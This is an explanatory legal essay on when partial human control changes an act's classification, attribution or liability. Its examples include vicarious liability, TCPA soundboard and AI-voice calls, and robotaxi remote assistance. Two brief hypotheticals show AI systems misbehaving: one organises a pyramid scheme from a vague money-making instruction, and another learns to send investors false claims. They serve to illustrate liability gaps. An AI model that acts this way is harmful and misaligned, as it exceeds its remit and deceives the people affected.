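# When partial human control does not change who or what legally acted

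## What an act is in law, whose it is and who answers for it

Partial human control means that a person shapes some, but not all, of what a machine does. For example, a call-centre worker chooses which recorded clip plays next, an official signs a decision that software drafted, or a remote employee answers a question from a self-driving taxi. Often the result is not a human act, and the person who took part does not have to answer for it. Courts dealt with acts that had several contributors long before computers existed, and under many of their rules, the mere fact that a person took part does little to determine who acted or who must answer for the act.

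The word "responsible" covers at least three legal questions, which is part of the difficulty. Classification means deciding what kind of act someone did under a legal rule, such as whether a killing was murder or whether a telephone call was prerecorded. Attribution means deciding whose act it was in law. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for an act or its results, and someone other than the actor can be liable. All three questions often concern the same person, which is probably why people rarely separate them. For example, a man who punches a stranger has committed an assault, the assault is legally his act, and he is liable for it.

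### A van and a parked car

The answers come apart in quite ordinary cases. Suppose that a courier company's driver, halfway through her round, reverses the van into a parked car because she was not looking. The kind of act is careless damage to property. It is not the English crime of criminal damage, which requires intent or recklessness. The act is the driver's, since nobody else touched the wheel. But the company has to pay for the car, even if it trained her well, maintained the van and did nothing wrong. (In principle the driver is liable too, though the car's owner will usually prefer to claim from a company with insurance.)

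A change in one fact can alter one of these answers and leave another the same. If she had rammed the car on purpose because it belonged to a neighbour she disliked, the kind of act would be different, but she would still be the actor. If she had borrowed the van on a Sunday to move a sofa, it would be the same careless act and still hers, but the company would probably owe nothing, because she was not doing its work. If the van's owner had been sitting beside her and directing the driving, a court might treat the driving as the owner's own.

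That last possibility comes from Australian case law, which the High Court of Australia reviewed in *Bird v DP* (2024). In an older case, *Soblusky v Egan*, the court had accepted that someone could be "driving by his agent" if he kept direction and control of the vehicle while another person handled it. In *Scott v Davis*, a pilot took an aeroplane on a joyride over which the owner kept no direction or control, and the pilot's conduct remained the pilot's. Both cases concern agency, in which one person authorises another to act for them or approves the act afterwards. The court said that the agent's act becomes the principal's act, and the principal is liable for it as for anything else he does. When an employer is liable for what an employee does, the act remains the employee's. Lawyers had used the phrase "vicarious liability" for both kinds of liability, but the court now uses it only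 for the second.

### Fault, defects and employment

Most criminal offences require a voluntary act and a mental state. A person whose arm jerks during a seizure has not acted in this sense. The mental state varies with the offence. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of perjury. A court can find perjury only if the witness knew that the testimony was untrue, or at least did not believe it, so a sincere mistake is not perjury.

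Negligence is the main route to compensation for careless harm, and it requires no guilty mind. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant took less than reasonable care, and that this caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The Law Commission considers a household robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The makers would have some difficulty arguing that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. But they may still avoid liability, because a company that took every reasonable precaution has not breached its duty. The family would then have nobody to sue for negligence, even though the injury was foreseeable in the abstract.

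Product liability covers some of these cases. Since the 1980s, European countries, including the UK, have held producers liable for harm from defective products, so a claim depends more on the state of the product than on the conduct of its makers. If suing the producer is impractical, the injured person may be able to claim against the importer or sometimes the supplier. According to the Law Commission, one purpose is to put the burden on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. It is uncertain how far this helps with AI. A robot is plainly a product, but the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the UK statute does not currently cover "pure software", including chatbots. The Law Commission is reviewing the position.

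An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault and nothing was defective. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024) gives the Australian test, which requires that the wrongdoer was an employee and did the wrong in the course or scope of the employment. The American rule is also limited to the scope of employment. Geistfeld (2024) discusses a Utah case in which an employee had allegedly threatened to withhold a woman's medication unless she performed sexual acts with him. The court held that the employer was not liable, because this was not the general kind of thing his job involved. English courts are more generous to claimants. They also impose liability where the relationship is only "akin to employment" and where the wrong is closely connected with the work (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

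The difference between the English and Australian positions mattered a great deal in *Bird v DP*. A Catholic priest had sexually abused a five-year-old boy on visits to the boy's home in 1971. The Victorian Court of Appeal found that canon law gave the bishop at least as much control over the priest as an employer would have had, and it held the diocese vicariously liable. The High Court reversed that decision because the priest was not an employee, and the majority thought arguments about control were out of place in a claim of this kind. The majority conceded that people might call the result harsh, and Justice Gleeson, who disagreed about the limits of the doctrine, called the case "a missed opportunity". The bishop's control over the priest did not make the diocese vicariously liable, because the rule depended on employment.

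Some duties are also non-delegable, which means that whoever owes them cannot pass them on. A hospital must ensure that its patients receive careful treatment, and an employer must ensure a safe system of work. If a contractor does the job carelessly, the hospital or employer has breached its own duty and is directly liable.

### Instruments and unwitting helpers

If someone throws a brick through a window, we would normally say that the thrower broke it, not the brick. Similarly, in criminal law, someone who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime counts as the perpetrator, and the helper is an "innocent agent". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who called the helper a "puppet". Krook also uses the old English case *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to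 their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, although his wife had given the child the apple.

The case is not a perfect example, since Saunders had meant to kill his wife and not the child. His wife had complete control of the last step. Nobody forced her to pass the apple on, and she could have thrown it away. But because she did not know it was poisoned, she could not have intended a death. Murder requires intent, so her control over the apple did not make her a murderer.

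The instrument rule applies only when a guilty person is using the instrument. If a user deliberately sets software to commit a fraud, the fraud is the user's. Krook also imagines a user who types only "make me lots of money" and finds out weeks later that the software has organised a pyramid scheme and hired people to run parts of it. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the people hired may have known nothing about it. Krook concludes that perhaps no one is criminally liable. This seems right for offences that require intent. It is less clear for offences where recklessness is enough, because a user who saw the risk and unreasonably took it could still be guilty.

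### Why software cannot itself be liable

No one can sue or prosecute an AI system, because AI systems are not legal persons. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons, and legal systems have given versions of the same status to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

This also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files. Krook finds the name appropriate because the software acts on a user's behalf. It is a little unfortunate for legal purposes, though, because an agent in the sense of *Bird v DP* is a person whose acts count as someone else's, and an AI agent is not a person of any kind.

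In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final statement on harms caused by AI. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is already liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. If software drove the courier's van, the company's business and the damage to the parked car would be the same, but there would be no employee whose negligence the company had to pay for. Special statutes on automated vehicles aside, the car's owner would have to show that the company was itself careless or that the product was defective.

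Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, expect a liability gap to open in this way as systems replace employees, and they favour a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI. The taskforce is less concerned, seeing no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI failures. It also says that a hospital or employer with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if the decision to use the system was careful. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the taskforce is describing remedies that remain and Lim and Morgan are describing one that disappears. Which matters more will depend on how often victims can prove carelessness or a defect in a system whose workings are obscure even to its makers.

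A more radical answer would be to make some AI systems legal persons. Claimants could then sue the system itself, but the Law Commission notes that developers might use this to shield themselves from claims, and that a judgment against a system is worth little unless the system has assets. In 2025 the Commission thought it unclear whether any AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality. For now, only humans and organisations can be liable for what a machine did.

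### The fact on which a rule turns

Engineers and regulators commonly describe human control by the person's place in the process. With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before the system's action takes effect, as when a doctor checks every AI diagnosis before the patient receives it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting, but a person watches it and can step in, as when a supervisor monitors automated share trades and can stop them. Neither term specifies what the person knows or decides, or whether the control is good enough to count as what philosophers and lawyers call meaningful human control. Whether control is meaningful is a separate question from the legal ones here.

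For the legal questions, it is better to start with the decisive element, the fact that determines whether a legal rule applies. For murder it is intent. For vicarious liability in Australia it is employment, and in *Soblusky* and *Scott* it was direction and control of the vehicle or aircraft. These examples suggest the hypothesis that a person's involvement changes the legal answer if and only if it affects the decisive element.

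In an example from the Law Commission, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false claims about the company's products win more agreements. English law makes it an offence to induce such agreements by making false statements knowingly or recklessly. If nobody reads the letters, a prosecutor may struggle to prove knowledge or recklessness. If an employee reads each letter, sees that it is false and approves it, that employee has the missing knowledge, though attributing it to the company is a further step. If the employee instead approves only the layout and the time of sending, without reading the text, the prosecutor is hardly better off, even though there is still a human in the loop.

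Later cases may disprove the hypothesis. Some rules have no single decisive fact. Negligence, for example, depends on what was reasonable in all the circumstances, and the degree of human supervision may affect that. Courts also disagree about what the element is. An English judge asking whether a priest's position was akin to employment could give weight to the bishop's control, but the Australian majority would not. The test also risks circularity, because once the outcome of a case is known, it is easy to pick a fact that the human did or did not influence and call it decisive. To avoid this, anyone applying the test has to identify the element from the wording or purpose of the rule before considering who won. A short statutory phrase, such as the American one about prerecorded voices on the telephone, is therefore a better place to begin than negligence.

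## How a rule classifies an act: calls made with recorded clips

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a federal statute on unwanted calls, nobody may "initiate any telephone call" to a residential line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person called has consented in advance or an exception applies. A neighbouring clause makes it unlawful to "make any call" to a mobile phone using such a voice. Recipients can sue for at least $500 per violation, so whether recorded clips count as a prerecorded voice matters a great deal to a company that calls a few hundred thousand homes.

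The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Telemarketing Sales Rule covers much of the same ground as the 1991 Act, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers. In 2008 the FTC amended its rule to bar telemarketers from initiating "any outbound telephone call that delivers a prerecorded message" without the consumer's written agreement. Both agencies had to classify the same technology, each under its own wording.

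An ordinary robocall is easy to classify because a machine dials and plays a recording, with no person on the caller's end. With soundboard software, a person is on the call, but the customer may never hear that person's voice.

### What a soundboard agent does

Soundboard software, also known as avatar technology, lets a call-centre worker, or "agent", talk to customers by pressing buttons that play short audio clips. The agent listens to the customer and chooses a reply, such as a clip about buying the product when the customer asks how to buy it. If no clip fits, the agent can break in and speak. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), noted that customers sometimes, but not always, find out that a human is on the line.

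The agent doesn't have to place the call either. Yodel Technologies used soundboard software to find customers for NorthStar Alarm Services, a home-security company. According to Manatt's *Oklahoma Federal Court Sides With Plaintiff's Vicarious Liability TCPA Claim*, an automated dialler placed Yodel's calls and passed a call to an agent only after checking whether a potential customer had answered.

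In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the D.C. Circuit summarised the advantages that the Soundboard Association, the industry's trade body, claimed for using recorded clips. The association said that recorded disclaimers are always accurate, and that call centres perform better and cost less to run. It said companies can also employ people whose accent or disability might make them hard for customers to understand, and that one agent can handle several calls at once, which is impossible for someone using their own voice.

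### The sellers' argument

Companies that sold through soundboard calls said that these were not robocalls at all. Their argument went roughly as follows:

1. The ban on prerecorded calls applies to calls with no live person on the line.
2. On a soundboard call, a live person controls what the customer hears.
3. So the ban does not apply to soundboard calls.

The claim that the ban is about calls with no live person had some support. When the FTC amended its rule in 2008, it explained that a sales call can be far more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end of the line". Yodel argued that a 1992 FCC order implied that only entirely prerecorded messages counted, as the National Law Review reported. NorthStar told the FCC that every soundboard call had a live operator, so nobody had to choose between sitting through an uninterrupted recording and hanging up (its petition appears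 in another National Law Review article). An article in Call Center Times pointed out that the FTC's rule requires prerecorded calls to include an automatic way to opt out, but a customer can simply tell a live agent to stop calling. If the opt-out mechanism is pointless on soundboard calls, the FTC probably had another kind of call in mind when it wrote the rule.

The difficulty is that neither ban contains any words about a live person being absent. Saunders (2019), replying to NorthStar on behalf of consumer groups, relied on the Act's word "voice". A clip is a prerecorded voice whether a person or a timer starts it, so it does not matter how much the agent interacts with the customer. The FTC's explanation from 2008 is also less helpful to the sellers than it looks, because the agency said that consumers would find even "interactive" prerecorded messages coercive or abusive. (It was presumably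 thinking of automated menus, not of people choosing clips, so this is only weak evidence against them.)

The sellers' argument also has a gap, because they needed to show what the bans cover and much of their evidence was about why the bans exist. Even if Congress and the FTC were mainly worried about calls with nobody on the line, the bans may cover other calls too. A speed limit exists to prevent accidents, but it still applies on an empty road. Legislators often choose wording broader than their purpose because it can be easier to apply.

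Whether a live person controls what the customer hears is a question of fact, and the answer probably varies between call centres. It also depends on what "control" means. A soundboard agent chooses between clips but cannot change their wording. An attentive agent with one customer and a large stock of clips might still hold something close to a conversation. An agent who must play the clips in a fixed order controls very little, and one handling three customers at once will miss some of what they say.

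### FTC staff change their minds

In September 2009, FTC staff accepted the sellers' argument. Call Assistant, a telemarketing company, had asked whether the new rule would apply to its soundboard calls. It said that its agents heard every word the customer said, chose what to play in response and could interrupt a recording at any time. Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, replied that the rule did not prohibit such calls. She wrote that no live agent controls "the content and continuity of what is said" on ordinary robocalls.

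Greisman's letter had two limits that became important later. It gave the opinion of staff, which did not bind the Commission, and it applied only as far as the company's actual practices matched its description. Companies in the industry nevertheless treated the letter as permission. They invested in the technology and cited the letter in their defence when consumers sued them.

Over the next seven years, the FTC received complaints about calls that did not work as Call Assistant had described. Some consumers said that the recordings did not answer their questions. Others said that they had asked for a human and not got one, or that the call had ended when they asked a question. Staff also collected evidence that some companies routinely had one agent hold separate conversations with several people at once.

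At a meeting with FTC staff in February 2016, representatives of a telemarketing trade group acknowledged that agents frequently handled several calls at once. One representative also said that if the FTC allowed only one call per agent, no call centre would use soundboard software, because the investment made sense only if agents could take more calls. The D.C. Circuit later recorded both statements. If the representative was right, companies were buying the software largely because it let them divide an agent's attention, whereas FTC staff had assumed in their 2009 letter that the agent would listen continuously. The Soundboard Association replied that the practices in the complaints broke the industry's code of conduct, and that the FTC should punish the companies responsible instead of restricting everyone.

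In November 2016, Greisman withdrew the 2009 letter, effective May 2017, for two main reasons. First, staff had assumed that the clips stood in for the agent's own voice, but clips let an agent hold several conversations at once, which nobody can do with their own voice. Second, soundboard calls "deliver a prerecorded message", which is what the rule covers.

These reasons have different consequences. If the only problem was that agents were handling several calls at once, a company could avoid the ban by giving each agent one call at a time. But if the problem is that the call delivers a recording, an agent's full attention makes no difference. Greisman relied on both reasons and on the growing number of complaints, so it is hard to tell which persuaded her.

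The two letters also show how easily people can disagree about which element is decisive. Staff thought in 2009 that it was whether a live agent controlled the conversation, but in 2016 they thought it was whether the call delivered a recording, although the rule's wording had not changed. Someone could have read the rule carefully in 2009, predicted wrongly whether the agent's involvement would matter, and remained wrong until 2016.

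### A lawsuit about something else

The Soundboard Association sued in January 2017. It mainly claimed that the new letter amounted to a new rule, which the FTC could not make without publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It also claimed that the regulation violated the First Amendment, because charities could play recorded messages without written consent to previous donors but not to first-time donors. The association did not ask the court to decide whether a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message.

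The association lost in April 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the letter only interpreted an existing rule, so the FTC did not have to invite comments. The court said that in deciding this, it was not judging whether the staff's new view was a good one. It also held that the restrictions were a lawful limit on speech.

In 2018 the D.C. Circuit threw out that decision and dismissed the case. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts can generally review an agency's action only when it is final. This letter was a staff opinion that the Commission remained free to disagree with, and the association could have asked the Commission itself for an opinion but had not. Judge Millett began her dissent by asking, "Why let reality get in the way of a good bureaucratic construct?" She had a point about the letter's practical effect, since the staff who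 wrote it were also in charge of enforcing the rule.

The D.C. Circuit left the FTC's letter in place without deciding whether it was right, but later descriptions made the ruling sound like more of an endorsement than it was. The title of the FTC's own blog post said that the decision "bolsters FTC position on soundboard tech", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC opinion applying TSR robocall consent requirement* (2018). JD Supra's *Cruise Line Sails Into Sea of TCPA* (2019), which also reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, acknowledged that the outcome depended on procedure but still described the FTC's interpretation as having "held up on appeal".

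### The first recording in *Braver*

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma answered the question in 2019, under the 1991 Act. Robert Braver had received a soundboard call from Yodel on behalf of NorthStar, and he sued both companies for himself and everyone else in the same position. In July the court gave judgment against Yodel without a trial. Yodel asked it to reconsider, or else to stop treating the recipients as a single class. The court refused and explained why in its November 2019 order in *Braver v. Northstar Alarm Services*.

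Yodel's agents worked in a call centre in India and followed a script that told them which buttons to press and in what order. Every initial call to a class member began when an agent played the first recording. The calls went to residential lines, and Yodel had not obtained consent from any class member. On these facts, Yodel had broken the law by the time the first recording played, whatever the agent did afterwards.

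Yodel said that its agents listened to one call at a time and had "human-driven conversations", and that some customers had even spoken directly to an agent. The court said that the agents' varying ability to imitate live conversation did not affect its ruling. Yodel had included links to six recordings of calls, which no longer worked when the judge tried them, but he said that this made no difference to the outcome.

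The court conceded that a footnote in its July ruling was too broad. The footnote had said that soundboard calls could not interact with customers except in preprogrammed and meaningless ways, which echoed a concern Congress had about automated calls. After Yodel objected, the court rewrote the sentence to describe only the call to Braver. But it added that the footnote had not affected the result. The Act's wording was clear and did not require a call to be free of human interaction, so there was no reason to consult the legislative history.

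This directly rejects the idea that the ban applies only to calls with no live person. Because it does not depend on whether Yodel's agents were attentive, it is a stronger ruling against the sellers than the factual half of Greisman's second letter, which a company with more conscientious agents could have tried to rebut.

The ruling is also narrower than Yodel claimed. Yodel argued that the court had in effect banned all soundboard calls, which would violate the First Amendment. It cited *Moser v. FCC*, a 1995 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the Act partly because callers could still make live calls, play recordings to people who had consented, or have a live speaker introduce a recording. The Oklahoma court answered that Yodel still had all these options. It said that it had never held that using "any soundboard technology" broke the law, and that its ruling was "pinned to the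 undisputed facts of this case". The court accepted that a live operator had pressed the button, but said that no live operator had introduced the message.

A few seconds of human speech at the start of the call might have changed its classification, even though several minutes of choosing clips did not. This makes more sense if the classification depends on the voice the customer hears when the call begins, rather than on the amount of human work. An agent who presses a button to play "hello" still opens the call with a recorded voice.

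Whether the calls were prerecorded was a separate question from whose calls they were and who had to pay. Yodel made the calls, but Manatt reports that the court also held NorthStar liable because Yodel was generating sales leads on NorthStar's behalf. Later in 2019, according to JD Supra, another court gave judgment against a cruise line over its soundboard calls.

### The FCC and AI voices

While the case was pending, NorthStar and Yodel also took the argument to the FCC. NorthStar asked it to rule that soundboard technology does not use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message, because an agent plays many short clips instead of one long recording. Yodel supported this and, in case it failed, asked for a waiver covering calls it had already made. The FCC rejected both requests on 18 December 2020 (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*).

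According to the introduction to the FCC's ruling, quoted in *FCC Declaratory Ruling Reaffirms Consent Standards for Soundboard Technology*, a caller needs consent for a call to a residential line that begins with an artificial or prerecorded voice message, even if a live agent "controls the initial" message. JD Supra's *New Year, New Rules* quotes the agency's finding that soundboard callers "use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message". Splitting the recording into clips did not remove the consent requirement. Like the Oklahoma court, the FCC focused on how the call begins.

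Three years later, the FCC applied the same reasoning to AI. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, the FCC confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that the Act covers AI-generated voices. The FCC announced that the commissioners were unanimous, and none of the companies and officials who had commented on the proposal opposed its conclusions.

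The Act covers both "prerecorded" and "artificial" voices. The word "prerecorded" fits poorly when an AI system makes up its replies during the call, but the FCC reasoned that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". If the AI system plays recorded clips instead, the voice is prerecorded. The caller needs consent in either case. The FCC added that technology claimed to be as good as a live agent is not exempt.

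To support this, the FCC cited its 2020 soundboard ruling. It said that having a live agent select the messages "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a recorded or artificial voice, and that the same rationale applies to AI. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by putting an employee in charge of what an AI voice says. Suppose an employee types every sentence and a computer reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. The employee completely controls the content, which is much more control than Yodel's agents had. But nobody is speaking the words, so the voice seems to be artificial under the FCC's reasoning.

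This could be hard on a worker who types because they cannot speak, and the Soundboard Association had a fair point when it mentioned employees with disabilities. The FCC's reasoning also does not clearly settle some cases, such as when a worker speaks normally and software changes their accent as they talk. A person is speaking the words, but the customer hears a partly synthetic voice. The agency's explanation suggests that this voice is not artificial, but its references to technology that resembles or emulates human voices might suggest that it is.

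The FCC's view also carries less weight in court than it used to. Many courts had treated its interpretations of the Act as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about advertising faxes, the Supreme Court held that district courts hearing private lawsuits must interpret the Act themselves. They should give the agency's reading appropriate respect but do not have to follow it. A judge could now disagree with the FCC about soundboards or AI voices.

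That may not happen often. The Oklahoma court ruled against Yodel a year before the FCC did, and it relied on the wording of the Act. For AI voices, the FCC cited a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision, *Trim v. Reward Zone*, which described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice produced by artificial intelligence. The word "artificial" naturally describes such a voice, even without the FCC's ruling.

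### A call that begins without the voice

The courts that ruled against soundboard calls all relied on how the calls began, and none had to decide whether a recorded voice later in a call would also break the law. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, addressed that question in January 2026 in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*.

Shortly before the 2020 election, the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard a text message asking him to vote. It came with a video of Ivanka Trump, which downloaded automatically but did not play unless he tapped it. Howard had not agreed to receive the message, and he argued that the committee had made a call using a prerecorded voice.

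The majority accepted that a text message is a "call", which the Ninth Circuit had already held in 2009, as Eric Goldman's blog post *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (2026) notes. It also accepted that the video contained a prerecorded voice. But the Act makes it unlawful to "make" or "initiate" a call using such a voice, and the majority took both verbs to be about how a call begins. Howard lost because this call began with written text and a silent video, and he would hear the voice only if he chose to play it.

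The majority thought this fitted the Act's purpose, which is to protect people from answering the phone and immediately having to listen to a recording. If a live caller asks whether you would like to hear a recorded message, you have not suffered that intrusion. The majority also worried that, under Howard's reading, a business that rings a customer and then puts them on hold might break the law by playing recorded information or music, though only if the music had singing.

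Judge Rawlinson dissented. She objected that the Act's "plain terms" do not require the call to start with the recorded voice, according to People For the American Way's *Trump Judge Casts Deciding Vote to Limit Telephone Consumer Protection Act*. *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, makes a similar complaint, as its title suggests. EPIC had filed a brief in the case arguing that texts with video messages should count.

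The dissenting view is easier to defend for mobile phones, where the verb is "make", than for residential lines, where it is "initiate". In ordinary English, someone who "makes a call using a headset" probably wears it for the whole call, so "make any call using a prerecorded voice" could include a voice that comes in halfway through. That reading is harder to apply to "initiate", which means to begin. The majority treated the two verbs alike, and the FCC uses them interchangeably. The hold-music example may not be decisive, since Congress or the FCC could deal with hold music separately.

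*"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes *Howard* as apparently the first federal appeals decision to draw this line so clearly. The decision does not help Yodel, whose calls began with a recording, but it suggests how a company might redesign its calls. An employee could greet the customer in their own voice, ask whether the customer is willing to hear from an AI assistant, and then hand over. That call would not begin with an artificial voice, so it would not need consent under *Howard*. A call in which the AI system speaks first and an employee joins later would need consent, even if it contained far more human conversation.

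Companies should be careful about relying on this decision, because it binds courts only in the Ninth Circuit and interprets the 1991 Act, not the FTC's rule, which is worded differently. In the Act, the words about the voice describe how the caller makes or initiates the call. The FTC's rule forbids the telemarketer to initiate a call "that delivers a prerecorded message", and a call can deliver a message well after someone has said hello. A sales call with a live greeting and a recorded pitch might therefore fall outside the Act and still be a prerecorded call under the FTC's rule.

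### When a click did matter

The 1991 Act also restricts autodialers, and a worker's click could change how a call made with one was classified. The clause on mobile phones makes it unlawful to call without consent using either an artificial or prerecorded voice or an "automatic telephone dialing system". For years the FCC described the basic function of such a system as dialling numbers without human intervention. Companies responded by having a computer line up the next number and an employee click to launch the call.

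This worked in several cases. In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), a federal court in New Jersey held that such a system was not an autodialer because a worker had to click before it placed a call. The click took very little time or judgement. The worker did not need to know anything about the person being called, and had much less influence over the conversation than a soundboard agent has. But the test was whether the machine dialled without human intervention, and the click was an intervention in the dialling.

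A case from Georgia is an even better comparison, because the same human act was relevant to both kinds of claim. National Law Review's *Mixed Decision* describes *Broughton v. DJ Acquisitions* (2019), in which tenants left voice messages asking for repairs and a computer system passed the messages on to maintenance technicians by phone. A technician sued his former employer over the calls. The court held that the system was not an autodialer, because it called nobody until a tenant had left a message. But it refused to dismiss the claim that the messages were prerecorded voices. The tenants' involvement defeated one claim and did nothing to the other. (The refusal only allowed the claim to continue, so it was not a finding that the employer had broken the law.)

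The Supreme Court then changed the test for autodialers in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), holding that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce telephone numbers. In a footnote, the Court observed that all devices need some human intervention, and it declined to make the law depend on how much automation is too much. In *Brickman v. Meta Platforms*, according to Public Citizen's summary, the Ninth Circuit read the definition more narrowly and required the generator to create the telephone numbers themselves. Public Citizen, a consumer group, disagreed and supported a request for a rehearing.

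After *Duguid*, a company that calls people from an existing list of customers will usually not be using an autodialer, whether or not anyone clicks. If its equipment does generate random numbers, a click may no longer keep that equipment from being classified as an autodialer. The worker in *Collins* could do the same job today on the same equipment, and the click would probably not affect the classification, because the decisive element has changed.

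People who sue over calls often allege both an autodialer and a recorded voice, since proving either is enough. In *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2026), a woman without a lawyer sued a debt collector that had called her hundreds of times. The judge found her annoyance understandable, but she lost on both claims.

The table compares how a click or tap affected the result under the 1991 Act.

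| Human act | Question | Decisive element | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker clicks to launch a call (*Collins*, 2018) | Is it an autodialer? | Human intervention in the dialling | Not an autodialer |
| A worker clicks to launch a call (after *Duguid*, 2021) | Is it an autodialer? | A random or sequential number generator | The click probably has no effect |
| A worker clicks to play the opening clip (*Braver*, 2019) | Is it a prerecorded call? | The voice that begins the call | Prerecorded |
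| The recipient taps to play a video (*Howard*, 2026) | Is it a prerecorded call? | The voice that begins the call | Not prerecorded |

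## Who operates a machine: remote driving and remote assistance

The 1991 Act depends on something observable, because anyone who answers the phone can hear whether a recorded voice is speaking. Traffic law puts most of its duties on whoever drives or operates a vehicle, and that person can be much harder to identify when the vehicle is empty. Robotaxis have no driver inside, but they still get help from people in offices, some of them on another continent. A worker who sends a car through a red light may have committed a traffic offence if this help counts as operating the car, but has only given bad advice if it does not.

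### How people help a car from a distance

Most companies take their terms from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its definitions depend on the "dynamic driving task", which roughly means steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road in real time. A remote driver performs this task from outside the vehicle. A remote assistant gives the driving software information or advice when it cannot work out what to do, but does not perform the task. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of an assistant confirming that an object in the road is an empty bag and that the car can safely proceed.

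In remote driving, a person at a desk watches video from the vehicle's cameras and steers and brakes the vehicle over a network. The video arrives with a delay, so the driver sees the road as it was a moment ago. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, about the length of a blink, can make remote driving dangerous.

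In February 2026, US Senator Markey asked seven companies what their remote workers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate remotely. Tesla said its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and software then limits its speed to 10 mph.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that it uses only remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, when a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a general pool of agents, and one with the right certification receives it. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, explains that the agent looks at the car's camera feeds and sensor data. The agent then answers a question or, for some requests, suggests a path around an obstacle. The software compares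 the suggestion with what the sensors detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it. This takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool. Meanwhile, the software keeps working on the problem, and Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. One person could not usefully watch that many cars at once, so Waymo is surely right that its agents do not supervise the fleet continuously.

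The definitions don't cleanly separate remote driving from remote assistance. At May Mobility, the software can propose a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour for a remote worker to approve. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a fast lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. An agent who used it would be deciding when the car moved, which seems fairly close to driving it.

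### From a pedal to a "go" button

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that many remote assistants are really drivers. He imagines a shuttle that follows a guide wire in the road, so the only driving left is stopping and starting at traffic lights. He then changes the arrangement a little at a time.

In Koopman's first scenario, a person sits in the shuttle with an accelerator and a brake, mistakes a red light for a green one, pulls away and hits someone. Koopman considers this person a driver who is responsible for the crash, even without a steering wheel. In a variant, ride-hail drivers attach their own cars to the guide wire, which changes who employs them but not who drives. In the second scenario, the driver moves to a remote office with a video feed and realistic controls. In the third, a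 touch screen with "stop" and "go" buttons replaces the pedals.

In scenario 4, software takes over handling the lights, while the remote driver watches and has to step in if it makes a mistake. In scenario 5, the software can also detect when its reading of a light's colour is uncertain. It then stops the shuttle and displays a question, and the driver presses "stop" for red or "go" for green.

By scenario 6a, the software is so reliable that the workers sit in a call centre and connect to a shuttle only when it needs an answer, and nobody watches it the rest of the time. Scenario 6b adds a fact that investigators discover after a crash: the "go" button is one of many inputs to a machine-learning system and does not control the motors directly. Training has still made it practically certain that the shuttle will move when someone presses "go".

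In scenario 7, the company makes no technical changes. It renames the workers "remote assistants" and announces that they give advice but do not directly control the vehicle.

Koopman does not set his argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Someone who decides that a vehicle should go, and whose command makes it go, is driving it, wherever they sit and whatever they press.
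2. When a robotaxi stops and asks about a traffic light, the remote worker's answer in practice decides whether it goes.
3. Neither machine-learning software in between nor a new job title breaks the connection between the answer and the movement.
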